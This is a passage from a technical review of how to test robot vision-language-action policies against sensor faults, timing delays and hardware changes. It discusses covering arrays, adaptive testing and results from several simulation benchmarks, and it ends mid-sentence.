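Software testers have an established way to reduce the number of combinations. A covering array is a table in which each row is a test and each column is a factor, such as the state of one channel. In a pairwise covering array, every pair of values from every two columns appears together in at least one row. The smallest interesting example has three channels that are each either normal or faulty:

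| Test | Camera | Force | Touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| 2 | Normal | Faulty | Faulty |
| 3 | Faulty | Normal | Faulty |
| 4 | Faulty | Faulty | Normal |

Any two columns of this table contain all four possible pairs of values, so these four tests cover every pair that the full set of eight would. Four are enough because each test checks three pairs at once.

The smallest possible covering array for six channels with four states each has 19 rows, one per test. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists this size among the known optimal values. At 50 rollouts per test, the array takes 950 rollouts, while testing every combination would take 204,800. A seventh channel raises the minimum only to 21 tests. Any such array needs at least 16 tests, because any two channels have 16 pairs of states.

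Arrays can also cover larger groups of factors, but this takes more tests. The tables in *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) show that covering every combination of three channels takes 64 tests for six channels and between 76 and 88 for seven. Covering every combination of four channels out of six takes between 257 and 340. Some sizes are given as ranges because finding the smallest array is hard. Hiess and Kampel (2025), in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, settled five such sizes for two-valued factors with a single computation that ran for almost 512 days. For testing, an array with a few more rows than the minimum works just as well.

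The case for covering arrays rests on how ordinary software fails. Hiess and Kampel cite analyses of failure reports in which most failures came from combinations of at most four to six inputs. This supports testing small groups of factors, but it doesn't justify testing only pairs. The evidence also comes from programs in which a particular combination of settings triggers a bug, whereas a robot policy can get gradually worse as its inputs degrade, and can fail without any fault.

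### What a covering array leaves out

**One fault can hide another.** In the robot example, three of each channel's four states are faults, whereas the values in a software-testing array are usually all legitimate settings, such as different browsers or screen sizes. If the 19 tests use the four states about equally often, the average test has between four and five faulty channels out of six. The robot will probably fail nearly all of these tests, so the results will be of little use for identifying which pairs are dangerous.

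Some pairs in the array would also go untested. Suppose one row contains a missing scene camera, a delayed touch pad and a noisy force sensor. If the robot can't find the plug without the scene camera, the touch pad never touches anything, so its delay has no effect. The pair of touch and force faults still counts as covered.

Faults can also offset each other. With π0, for example, zeroing the proprioceptive input undid most of the harm from closing the gripper too early. A tester who tested only the two faults together could conclude that neither was serious.

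Limiting the number of faults in each test is therefore safer for sensor faults. Running each of the 135 two-fault cases with the other four channels normal avoids most of the masking. Allowing three faults per test would reduce the number of tests, but not below 48. Each of the 18 faults has to be tested with 15 faults on other channels, at most two at a time, so it must appear in at least eight tests. Either plan also needs the 18 single-fault tests, because engineers can't interpret a joint failure without knowing what each fault does alone.

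**Timing and severity are continuous.** A "delayed" sensor could be late by anything from a millisecond to a minute. T-Rex was trained with touch delays of up to 12 steps, so a test at eight steps would not show how it handles a delay of 16. Delaying two channels equally is also a different test from delaying only one, because the two channels stay aligned with each other.

When a fault begins also matters. Losing the force signal may be harmless while the arm crosses empty space but harmful when it is halfway through inserting a part into a socket. If testers divide a task into five phases and let each fault begin in any of them, the 18 single faults become 90 conditions and the 135 two-fault cases become 3,375.

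Testing only the strongest version of each fault can miss failures that milder versions cause. The best evidence for this comes from outside robotics. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) gave four vision-language models 1,500 questions about images. They altered the image in five ways and the wording of the question in five ways, each at four strengths, and ran all 400 combinations for every question. In one case, a slightly blurred image and a question with a few misread characters each left the answer correct, but together they changed it from "black" to "brown".

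Of the questions that two versions of Qwen answered correctly in the original form and in all 40 single-change tests, the models got 26% to 29% wrong under at least one combination of changes. Wan and Wang then kept only the questions that the models also answered correctly under all 25 combinations at maximum strength. The models still got 11% to 14% of those wrong under some weaker combination. Part of the reason is that the stronger changes didn't contain the weaker ones. A heavily misspelled question had its errors in different places from a lightly misspelled one. The same would be true of random sensor noise.

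Fewer than 0.6% of the joint tests failed for either Qwen model, so the average score would have looked excellent. Random variation explains few of these failures, because about 90% recurred when the researchers reran the tests.

**Tests that cover the inputs can still miss failures.** Wan and Wang also measured how well a covering array finds failures. They treated the type and strength of each change as four separate factors and built arrays of 25 tests per question. In the two Qwen models, the arrays found 53% and 57% of the questions that could fail. Picking 25 combinations at random would have found about 43%, while starting with the strongest changes found 65% and 68%. Ordering the tests by where other models had failed found about 80%. The arrays included every pair of values, but the failures tended to depend on all four at once.

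These models answer one question about one picture, whereas a robot's actions change its next inputs, so a single test condition can lead to even more varied behaviour in a robot. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, found this with a simulated surgical robot that withdraws a needle from an eye. They divided the possible starting positions into a grid and tested every cell. Random and evolutionary searches still found further kinds of failure, because starting positions in the same cell could lead to different behaviour. Covering 100% of the conditions that testers listed therefore doesn't show what share of the robot's possible failures they have seen.

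### Letting earlier results choose the next test

Adaptive testing chooses each test using the results so far, whereas a covering array fixes every test in advance. Liao and colleagues tried adaptive testing on a real UR5e arm running π0, which they had trained further on three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside.

The experiment varied three factors: the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, the height of the table (three values) and the position of the scene camera (three values). That makes 1,089 combinations per task. The experiment covered all 2,331 combinations that remained across the three tasks after excluding positions that the arm couldn't reach or where objects would overlap. Scoring included partial progress, so a robot that touched the block without lifting it scored higher than one that never approached it.

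The adaptive method needs a second, much smaller model that predicts the robot's score in settings nobody has tested yet. One of the types they tried, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar settings give similar scores. It measures the similarity between two settings x and x′ as

k(x, x′) = exp(−Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²/ℓᵢ²)

where xᵢ is the value of factor i and ℓᵢ controls how quickly similarity fades as that factor changes. The software learns each ℓᵢ from the results. After one noise-free test at x′, the remaining uncertainty about x is 1 − k², as a share of what it was before. A nearby setting with k = 0.9 keeps only 19% of its uncertainty, while a distant one with k = 0.1 keeps 99%. The next test should therefore go somewhere far from the earlier ones, at least in the factors that matter. The full procedure is:

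1. Run 30 settings chosen at random.
2. Fit the prediction model to the scores.
3. Find the untested setting that would be most informative.
4. Run the robot there, add the score to the data and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

With a limit of 100 trials, the adaptive methods typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials. They needed 50 to 65 fewer trials to match random testing on a measure that also scores the model's uncertainty estimates. The best method overall used a group of neural networks and tested the settings where their predictions differed most.

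These reductions are useful but modest. At about a minute per trial, 20 to 40 trials take less than an hour, though they would take far longer if each reset took 20 minutes. Liao and colleagues also describe random testing as a strong baseline. They made the comparison by replaying their 2,331 recorded results in different orders. They had one result per setting, so the comparison assumes that the robot would score the same if it repeated a setting. They observed that it mostly did, but a policy that succeeds 60% of the time in the same scene would need repeated trials.

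It is also unclear whether the savings would carry over to sensor faults. A result at one table position helps predict results at nearby positions. The fault types "noisy", "delayed" and "missing" have no natural order, so a result for one may be little help in predicting the others. The method should work better for different severities of the same fault, such as delays of 50, 100 and 150 milliseconds, unless performance collapses between two of them.

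Testers who use an adaptive method shouldn't report the plain average of its trials as the robot's success rate, because the method picks settings where its predictions are uncertain, and these may be harder or easier than usual. The average of the small model's predictions over all settings is a better estimate. The method is designed to predict the score across all settings rather than to find dangerous failures, so a tester who wants the worst cases needs a selection rule that targets them.

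### When the full count is too high

The figure of 4,096 is correct only if the policy reads all six channels and each can fail independently. If the policy's code never reads one of them, that channel's state makes no difference and only 1,024 combinations remain. The count also falls to 1,024 if two channels come from one sensor and always share its faults.

Engineers should be more careful with a channel that the policy reads but seems to ignore. A touch pad may have no measurable effect while the cameras work, yet affect the robot's actions once a camera fails. Single-fault tests can't rule this out. Engineers can confirm that an input is disconnected only by checking the code. Further training may change how much the policy uses any connected input.

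Some faults make others irrelevant. In LIBERO-MOR, the strongest version of missing proprioception replaces every reading with zeros. If the software does this after adding noise to the readings, the noise has no effect, so six of the 2,079 two-perturbation settings would repeat a single-perturbation one. More tests could be redundant in the six-channel example, where a quarter of the 4,096 combinations include losing the scene camera. If that loss alone reduces success to zero, further faults can't lower it. These combinations may still need testing for safety, because the success rate counts a robot that stops and a robot that pushes harder as the same failure.

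If the effects of sensor faults simply added up, engineers could predict all 135 two-fault cases from the 18 single faults, and the two-fault tests would be largely unnecessary. Liao and colleagues found roughly this pattern for the factors they tested. Moving the camera and changing the table height together reduced performance by about the sum of the two separate reductions. But engineers have good reason to expect otherwise when sensors back each other up. If either of two cameras is enough for a task, the robot performs almost as well after losing one but fails after losing both.

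A training result suggests that covering every pair of conditions can be enough when the factors are independent. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, giving 64 possible instructions. Training on 16 instructions that included every pair of choices gave 78.2% success on the 48 unseen instructions, compared with 78.6% overall after training on all 64. In a second task, where the right container for one object depended on the choice for another, the training examples also had to show that dependence. By analogy, testing only pairs is safer for channels that the policy uses separately than for channels it has to compare, such as two camera views that together give depth.

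Many combinations are too rare to matter. Suppose each of the six channels is faulty in 1% of rollouts, independently of the others. Then 94.1% of rollouts have no faults, 5.7% have one and 0.14% have two. Only about 2 in 100,000 have three or more, although combinations with that many faults make up 96% of the total.

Real faults are often correlated. If all three cameras plug into the same USB hub, a loose hub cable disconnects all three at once, and that three-fault case may be more common than any two-fault case. A test plan based on pairs of faults would miss it. Before choosing combinations, engineers should list what the channels share, such as power supplies, cables, clocks and computers, and test the failure of each shared part as a separate condition.

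## What happens when one input is noisy, blocked or missing?

One bad input can cut a policy's success rate by half or more, but the effect varies greatly between models. Some fail almost every attempt without proprioception, while others are barely affected. Most of the evidence comes from simulation, where testers can repeat a scene exactly and change one thing.

### Paired tests and relative robustness

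In a paired test, the policy attempts the same task twice from the same starting state, once normally and once with a perturbation, which is a deliberate, controlled change to an input, the robot or the scene. Suppose a policy succeeds in 190 of 200 scenes normally and in 150 of them with a blurred camera. Its relative robustness is

150 / 190 = 79%

The pairs also show how many scenes changed outcome, which this ratio leaves out. The net loss of 40 successes could mean that 40 scenes went from success to failure, or that 50 did and another 10 went the other way. In the second case, the blur changed the outcome in 60 scenes rather than 40.

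Chen and colleagues used paired tests for LIBERO-MOR, their November 2026 benchmark. They ran seven VLAs from the same 200 starting scenes, both normally and under each of the 22 perturbations at three severities, for a total of 93,800 rollouts.

| Model | Normal success | Average success when perturbed | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
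| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 52.6% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 50.2% |

GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA have the same success rate in normal conditions, but their rates differ by nearly eight points under perturbation. AVA-VLA and UniVLA keep a similar share of their normal success rate when perturbed, but AVA-VLA still succeeds ten points more often because its normal rate is higher. Reporting that share without the success rates can therefore make a weak policy look as good as a strong one.

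The perturbations fall into five domains: ten affect vision, four language, three proprioception, three the robot's actions and two the environment. Only the vision, language and proprioception perturbations are input faults. The action perturbations change commands after the policy produces them, and the environment perturbations change the objects. Mean relative robustness was 54% for proprioception, 55% for vision, 56% for language, 61% for actions and 74% for the environment. The overall score counts every perturbation equally, so vision makes up almost half of it. A factory with good lighting and an unreliable network would need different weights.

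### Averages that describe no model

Occlusion reduced robustness the most. When Chen and colleagues covered 10%, 20% or 40% of the image with a random shape, mean relative robustness fell to 32.7%. Noise in the hand's pose had the next largest effect, reducing it to 39.1%. Both perturbations hurt every model, with relative robustness ranging from 23% to 44% under occlusion and from 29% to 51% under pose noise.

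Motion blur and distracting instructions have only slightly higher averages, at 45.9% and 48.5%, but relative robustness varies widely between models, from 2% to 69% for blur and from 0.4% to 72% for distracting instructions. The next table gives the success rates of five of the models at the strongest setting.

| Model | Occlusion | Hand-pose noise | No proprioception | Motion blur | Distracting instruction |
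|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21.5% | 31.0% | 70.5% | 0.5% | 71.0% |
| TBD-VLA | 19.0% | 32.5% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 60.5% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 20.5% | 16.5% | 64.5% | 53.0% | 61.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7.5% | 11.5% | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| UniVLA | 8.0% | 11.0% | 55.0% | 1.0% | 47.5% |

π0.5 and TBD-VLA have almost the same overall score and opposite weaknesses. π0.5 can do without proprioception but not without a sharp image, while TBD-VLA handles blur well and fails almost completely without proprioception. An engineer who chose between them on the overall score would learn nothing about which sensor to protect.

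When zeros replaced every proprioceptive reading, TBD-VLA, AVA-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT kept 0.5%, 5.3% and 7.0% of their normal success, respectively. The other four models succeeded about as often as when the software dropped only a tenth of the readings. The average relative robustness of all seven models is roughly 40%, far from the result for any of them.

Averaging over fault severities also hides large differences. TBD-VLA's success rate was 68% when a tenth of the readings were missing, 39.5% when half were and 0.5% when all were. The software also filled in missing readings differently depending on the setting. At the mildest setting, it repeated the previous reading, which is nearly correct during a slow movement. At the others, it inserted zeros, and the model's unfamiliarity with them may account for some of the drop.

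OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA failed even with the mildest distracting instruction, which added one irrelevant clause to the original. OpenVLA-OFT did much better with paraphrases, vague wording and typing errors, keeping 64% to 67% of its normal success rate. Its weakness is specific to extra clauses, so engineers relying on an average score for "language" would try to fix the wrong problem.

### Three reasons for caution about the scores

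**Almost invisible changes caused surprisingly large drops in success.** Saving the camera image as a JPEG at quality 90, which most people could not tell from the original, reduced π0.5's success from 97% to 74.5%. Each of the 22 perturbations lowered this model's success by at least 21 points at its mildest setting. The smallest drops for TBD-VLA, GR00T-N1.7, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA were between 17 and 23 points. Even more surprisingly, π0.5 succeeded 75.5% of the time with one irrelevant object on the table and 93% with five.

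This pattern suggests that something besides the perturbation differed between the normal and perturbed runs, possibly the time limit. Chen and colleagues end rollouts after 220 steps, but *PredVLA* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) reports that demonstrations in LIBERO-Long, a quarter of the tasks, average 276 steps. If the perturbed robots rarely finished those tasks in time, success would be at most about 75%, close to where π0.5's results cluster under the mildest perturbations. However, the published limit applies to the normal runs too, and it would not explain the 93%. Running the perturbation software with the perturbation strength set to zero would show whether the software itself lowers success.

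Until someone finds the cause, it is safer to compare perturbations with each other than with the normal score. Losing all proprioception lowers π0.5's score by only four points more than the JPEG compression does.

**Pose noise hurts models that don't seem to need the pose.** GR00T-N1.7 succeeds 64.5% of the time with no proprioception, but only 16.5% with strong noise in the hand's pose. A wrong reading can be worse than a missing one if the policy acts on it, and an error of 5 cm is large for a robot reaching for a bowl. But according to its specification, the benchmark removes readings at the "sensor" and adds pose noise to the "state". If the noisy state also reaches the software that moves the arm, the 39.1% reflects more than a bad input to the policy. Another benchmark, LIBERO-RIG, reports a conflicting result for pose noise.

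**The severity scales are not comparable across inputs.** There is no common measure for comparing a patch that covers 40% of an image with a pose error of 5 cm and 15 degrees. Smaller patches and larger pose errors could reverse their ranking. The results can show that one model tolerates blur better than another, because both faced the same blur, but not that cameras are more fragile than joint sensors.

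The benchmark also covers only one simulated robot, with five starting states per task and one perturbation at a time.

### Small errors in the robot's actions

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *RobustVLA*, finding that models were most fragile to noise in their actions and tolerated much more noise in their inputs. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and its variant π0-FAST on LIBERO with 17 perturbations: five to actions, six to camera images, three to the environment and three to instructions. To compare noise across signals, they expressed it as a percentage of the largest value each signal allows. Action noise of 2.5% cut π0's success to 52.4%, and 5% made it fail every time.

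Guo and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift. Because one wrong movement makes another more likely, the total error over T steps can grow with T² instead of T in the worst case. Camera noise doesn't move the robot unless it changes the chosen action.

In LIBERO-MOR, perturbing actions did less damage than perturbing vision, language or proprioception. π0.5 scored 73% with random action noise at a standard deviation of 0.01, and 68.5% at 0.1. Guo and colleagues report that π0 failed completely at a noise level they also call 0.1. The difference between the models hardly seems enough to explain this gap. The two teams may have scaled the actions differently before adding the noise, in which case 0.1 would correspond to a different physical error in each study. A test report should give action noise in millimetres and degrees.

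Expressing noise as a percentage of each input's allowed range doesn't make noise levels comparable either. An error of 2.5% in every movement might mean a badly worn motor, while a camera might produce that much pixel noise whenever the light is dim.

### Training with the worst perturbation

Guo and colleagues also developed a training method, RobustVLA, which adds two terms to π0's usual training error:

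L = L_normal + L_in + L_out

For L_out, the software searches for the change δ to a demonstrated action, limited to 0.03, that most increases the training error. It then trains the model on both the changed action and the original. For L_in, it perturbs the images or the instruction and trains the model to still produce the same action, because a dirty lens, for example, doesn't change where objects are.

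The software also has to choose which input perturbation to practise. At training step n, it picks the perturbation i with the highest value of

rᵢ + α√(log n / nᵢ)

where rᵢ is how much the perturbation increases the error and nᵢ is how often the software has already picked it. The first term favours perturbations that the model handles badly. The second grows for those it has neglected, so none drops out because of one unlucky early result. The constant α sets the balance.

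| Perturbation group | π0 | π0 with RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 44.5% | 53.3% |
| Camera images | 62.6% | 90.0% |
| Environment | 74.8% | 76.9% |
| Instructions | 80.9% | 88.5% |
| All 17 perturbations | 62.6% | 76.6% |

The average gain is 14 points over π0 and 12.6 points over BYOVLA, an earlier method that edits distracting regions out of the image. Success under normal conditions hardly changed, at 95.5% compared with 96.0%, so relative robustness rose from 65% to 80%. Training with randomly chosen perturbations gave an average of 61.8%, slightly worse than no robustness training.

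Most of the improvement came from image faults. For example, success with dead pixels rose from 20.8% to 93.8%. The model was trained on perturbed images and instructions, so the table mainly shows that training can prepare a policy for known faults. The test that pushed the robot with an external force better indicates the effect on unfamiliar faults, because training did not include it. Success in that test rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%.

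The researchers also tested a real arm on four tasks, with 25 demonstrations per task. Without perturbations, every method succeeded every time. With perturbations, RobustVLA beat the best alternative by 65.6 percentage points. On one task, increasing the number of demonstrations from 25 to 100 narrowed the gap, raising π0's success rate from 37.5% to 65% and RobustVLA's from 92.5% to 95%. Each of these percentages comes from about 40 rollouts.

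### Instructions that the policy ignores

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The largest losses came from moving the camera and from starting the arm in a different posture, which cut π0's success rate from 94.2% to 15.8% and 6.6% respectively. Image noise and blur affected some models much more than others. UniVLA's success rate fell from 95.2% to 25.3%, while π0 still succeeded 79.4% of the time.

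Rewording the instructions lowered scores by an average of 25.3 points, the second-smallest drop among the changes tested. OpenVLA-OFT's score fell by only 15.6 points. Fei and colleagues suspected that the model made little use of the instructions, and ran two further tests.

In one test, researchers left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded almost as often as before on the tasks in which the robot picks up a named object, and its success rate fell a lot only on the long tasks. In a second test, they changed the target, for example by asking for the tomato sauce in a scene where the model had learned to pick up the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually carried on with the original task.

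Changing the target named in the instruction is a more informative test than removing the instruction. If each training scene always came with the same task, a policy can succeed without an instruction by inferring the task from the image. Changing the target makes the old action wrong, so a policy that ignores the words will fail. Objects that look identical but differ in weight or stiffness can test touch and force in the same way.

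Fei and colleagues go further and say that almost all the models ignore instructions, but their own results don't fully support this. Rewording the instructions lowered the original OpenVLA's score by 49.7 points and π0's by 33.2, which could not happen if the text had no effect on them. OpenVLA-OFT's collapse under LIBERO-MOR's distracting clauses also shows that a model can manage without an instruction and still be disrupted by an unfamiliar one, so blank text and bad text are different faults.

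The team also replaced camera images with black frames. Success fell to nearly zero when every camera was black, but models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts when only the outside camera was black. These models therefore use their cameras, even where they make little use of the words.

LIBERO-Plus is also one of the few benchmarks with a systematic test of paired faults. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each of six perturbations and under each pair of them. If two perturbations acted independently, their relative robustness would multiply:

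R₁₂ = R₁ × R₂

If the success rates are multiplied, two faults that each leave 80% of normal success should together leave 64%. The measured pairs of faults consistently left less than this calculation predicts. For this model at least, estimates based on single-fault results are too optimistic when two faults occur together.

### When wrong data is worse than no data

PredVLA has 0.68 million trainable parameters, while most VLAs have billions. Unusually, it predicts its next camera and joint readings, and the real readings affect it only through the prediction error. If engineers switch off the correction from this error, the robot acts without using its sensors, but it still succeeds in 74% to 79% of attempts on the three sets of short tasks.

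Sawada and Kasahara replaced part of the recent sensor data with readings from an unrelated rollout. Swapping half of the camera data changed the success rate by less than five points on each set of tasks. Swapping a quarter of the proprioceptive data lowered the success rate by 5.7 points on tasks that vary where objects are, 4.4 points on tasks that vary the goal, and 49.7 points on tasks that vary the object to pick up.

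That last drop takes success from about 90% to 41%, well below the 78% the same policy achieves with no sensor data. Every swapped reading was a normal value the robot had recorded, so a check for impossible numbers would have missed the swaps. For this policy, switching off a suspect sensor would have been safer than using its readings.

The result is consistent with LIBERO-MOR's finding that covering cameras is especially harmful. PredVLA can do much of each task from memory, and its camera data passes through a fixed encoder that the researchers did not train on robot images. Sawada and Kasahara warn against treating the test as evidence of general robustness, since they changed only the input data and not the environment.

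### Tests that corrupt touch or force

LIBERO-MOR, RobustVLA and LIBERO-Plus have no touch or force channel. The evidence for touch and force sensors comes from smaller studies, which usually remove the signal entirely.

In *TacInno*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) replaced the touch input of five trained policies with a fixed picture of a sensor touching nothing. Their own policy, TacInno-VLA, still reached a simulated can, but its success rate at lifting it fell from 88% to 0%. The other four policies kept 83% to 95% of their original success rates. On a bottle-lifting task, the touch policy FTP-1 did better without touch input, although that comparison used only 25 scenes.

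TacInno-VLA has the worst relative robustness of the five models, but it had learned to use touch the most and had the highest average success across six tasks, at 87.5%. The others lost little because they relied little on the touch sensor. Relative robustness is distorted in the same way when a policy neglects its camera.

In the real-robot version of the test, which ran 50 trials on each of four tasks, TacInno-VLA averaged a 70.5% success rate with touch and 40.0% when the no-contact picture replaced its touch input. A version trained without touch averaged 51.5%. The model's reliance on touch, measured by the drop when the input was replaced, is therefore 30.5 points, and the benefit of touch over training without it is 19 points. A robot whose touch sensor failed in this way would do worse than one that never had the sensor.

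*CoTacWAM* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested four policies on a real robot with either touch or the wrist camera removed. The table combines the results for wiping a whiteboard and moving a piece of tofu, with 20 trials of each.

| Policy | All inputs | No touch | No wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTP-1 | 18 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| N0-VTLA | 16 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| N0-TWAM | 17 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
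| CoTacWAM | 33 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 29 of 40 |

For the first three policies, losing the wrist camera was far worse than losing touch, even though developers had built all three to use touch. CoTacWAM was trained with some inputs missing, and it also receives a signal marking each input as present or absent. It can therefore distinguish a dead touch pad from one that is touching nothing. In the TacInno test, the no-contact picture makes those two cases impossible to tell apart. The comparison doesn't show whether the training, the signal or another part of CoTacWAM's design caused the difference.

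Losing touch input may hardly matter when a task involves little contact. *AT-VLA* (2026) ran one trained model with and without touch input. Without it, the model did about as well as camera-only policies at moving objects and opening a drawer.

Few teams have tested noisy inputs, which are a different fault from missing ones. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (2026) replaced force readings with random noise but also retrained each policy on that noise, so the test measures whether force data is useful, not what happens when a working sensor fails. ForceVLA's success rate at inserting a key fell from 42.5% to 15.0%, which is better evidence that its force sensor helps than its original tests provided. Its success rate at inserting a plug did not change significantly.

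*Compact Visuotactile World Models for Lifting* (2026) used more realistic errors. The researchers took the errors a force estimator had made on recordings from a real gel sensor and added them to the force signal in simulated lifting. These errors could create a false contact in empty air. Success didn't change over 330 runs, but the researchers call this weak evidence of robustness because the errors came from one sensor and covered a narrow range of forces. In *WiTac* (2026), He, Chen and colleagues added random noise to recorded touch data. A touch encoder's output changed less when the encoder also received wrist images, but a test on recordings doesn't show whether the noise would have made the robot drop anything.

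None of these studies tests a touch signal that freezes, lags or slowly drifts while a real robot is working. A frozen sensor could be especially dangerous. If it stops updating during a firm grasp, it will keep sending normal-looking readings of that grasp after the object has slipped out.

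## What happens when the sensors work but the robot's setup has changed?

A robot can fail while every sensor works, because a change in its setup can alter how the readings relate to each other. Suppose someone bumps a camera and it now points a few degrees to the left. The images are still sharp and the joint readings still accurate, but a cup in the middle of the picture is no longer where the policy learned to reach.

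A dirty lens changes p(x), the distribution of camera images, so the shift is within one channel. A shift between channels can leave p(x) and the distribution of reported hand positions, p(y), as they were in training but change p(x, y), the distribution of images and positions that occur together. Suppose the hand's position ranged from 0 to 50 cm in training, and the reported position always matched the image. If the reported position is now 2 cm too high, nearly every value still falls between 0 and 50 cm, so checking either channel alone doesn't reveal the error.

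The relation between commands and movements can shift in the same way, such as when a new controller carries out the same command more forcefully. Many real changes cause both problems. For example, moving a camera a long way produces unfamiliar pictures and changes how positions in the picture correspond to positions of the hand.

### Readings that arrive out of step

If a hand moves at 0.2 metres per second and the image is 100 milliseconds older than the pose reading, the image shows the hand

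0.2 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.02 m

behind its reported position. Two centimetres is enough to miss a socket. The error disappears when the arm stops, so a calibration check on a stationary robot would not reveal it.

*Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) measured such delays on a real robot. The camera timestamped each image about 18 ms after the exposure, and the computer received it another 33 ms later. Joint readings were about 26 ms old on arrival. The model then took 62 ms to compute its actions, and the arm took 15 ms to respond to a command.

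These delays can affect training and use differently. *Realtime-VLA V2* (2026) explains that engineers pair recorded images and joint readings by timestamp. With the delays above, the image in each recorded pair would be about 9 ms newer than the joint reading. If the live software simply takes the latest image and joint reading to arrive, the image would be about 24 ms older. For a hand moving at 0.2 metres per second, this 33 ms change creates a 6.6 mm position error relative to what the policy learned, which matters much more when handling a plug than a bowl.

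Delayed sensor readings harm performance even when all of them are delayed equally. *Homeward* (2026), which studies policies whose cameras have moved, gave simulated robots images and joint readings from 0.25 seconds earlier. The unmodified policies lost 15 to 48 percentage points of success, because a policy that plans from the arm's earlier position repeats movements the arm has already made. When the robot instead held still for 0.25 seconds before each action chunk, the change in success with *Homeward*'s own method ranged from −3.3 to +0.3 points, even though the camera kept drifting.

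*FutureRTC* (2026) tested π0.5 and a smaller model, SmolVLA, with delays of 5 to 20 steps. Correcting the robot state (the joint readings) but keeping the old image helped only slightly, while also predicting the current visual features helped a lot. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) includes a test for uneven delays, in which one camera lags or freezes while the other stays current.

### Eleven changes to one robot

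*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tests nine models on a simulated robot, changing its hardware in 11 ways but keeping its tasks the same. The benchmark covers 881,500 rollouts, with five severities of each change and 500 rollouts per model in each condition. The table gives average success at the middle severity for the eight models that ran all the tasks. Those models averaged 93.2% success with the hardware unchanged.

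| Change | Middle setting | Does it alter the images? | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera moved | 20° around the workspace, 1.2 times nearer or farther | Yes | 44.8% |
| Scene camera turned in place | 10° | Yes | 59.6% |
| Robot base moved | 5 cm and 10° | Yes | 69.2% |
| Commands executed in a rotated direction | 10° | No | 75.2% |
| Different camera lens | Field of view 8° wider or narrower | Yes | 77.7% |
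| Different control rate | 50 Hz instead of 20 Hz | No | 78.6% |
| Table raised or lowered | 4 cm | Yes | 84.6% |
| Gripper pads worn or oversized | 15% | Only close up, in the wrist view | 84.6% |
| Wrist camera moved | 4° and 10 mm | Yes | 89.0% |
| Commands too strong or too weak | 20% | No | 90.8% |
| Noise in the reported hand pose | 10 mm and 2° | No | 93.1% |

Averaged over all the changes, success fell by less than two percentage points at the mildest setting. It was 84.5% at the next setting, which included changes such as a 5° turn of the camera or a 2 cm shift of the base. Success was 76.7% at the middle severity and 50.9% at the highest.

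As in LIBERO-MOR, the ranking depends on the chosen settings, and Cui and colleagues don't claim that theirs match the drift of real robots. They did check that the changed tasks were still possible. For instance, for the rotated commands, they replayed human demonstrations with the opposite rotation added, and these succeeded about as often as normal replays.

The number of rollouts makes the results look more precise than they are. If all 168,000 rollouts at the middle severity were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 76.5% to 76.9%. But they come from only 40 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Allowing for this widens the interval to between 74.2% and 78.9%.

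These tests all use one simulated arm and change one thing at a time, but *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) describes a test of π0.5 that combines a turned scene camera with delays of up to eight steps. That combination is closer to the state of a robot after months of use.

### Faults that leave the images unchanged

Four of the changes leave the picture exactly as it was for a given position of the arm and objects. One is an error in the calibration between camera and arm, which makes the robot execute each command a in a rotated direction:

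a′ = R(θ)a

If θ is 10° and the policy commands a 10 cm movement straight toward a plug, the hand ends up 1.7 cm from where it should be. The next image shows the error, but the correction is also rotated. OpenVLA-OFT also executes eight actions before it receives another image. At 25°, average success was 27.9%, the lowest among the 11 changes at their highest severity.

Training on altered images doesn't prepare a policy for rotated commands. It teaches the policy to produce the same action when a task is seen from different viewpoints. For example, in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), three synchronised cameras film each real demonstration, so one action is correct for all three views. When commands are rotated by θ, the image stays the same but the correct command changes from a to R(−θ)a. To find the new command, a policy has to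 compare its earlier commands with the movements that followed, and altered images give it no practice at that.

Cui and colleagues tested this with OFT-Plus, a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained further on the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus. Averaged over the five severities, OFT-Plus succeeded 78.7% of the time when the scene camera was moved, compared with 59.0% for the original, and 86.7% of the time when the camera was turned, compared with 70.1%. With rotated commands it succeeded 66.3% of the time, against 67.3% for the original. It was also no better with a moved wrist camera, because its training had altered only the scene camera. Cui and colleagues also trained OpenVLA-OFT on varied camera positions themselves, but this didn't help with faults outside the images, and it lowered success on the long tasks under normal conditions.

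X-VLA was hardly affected by the rotation, averaging 96.8% compared with 97.6% normally. Instead of a relative movement, it outputs a target position for the hand, and the controller keeps working out the remaining distance. If e is the remaining error and the arm covers a fraction ρ of it per step, then

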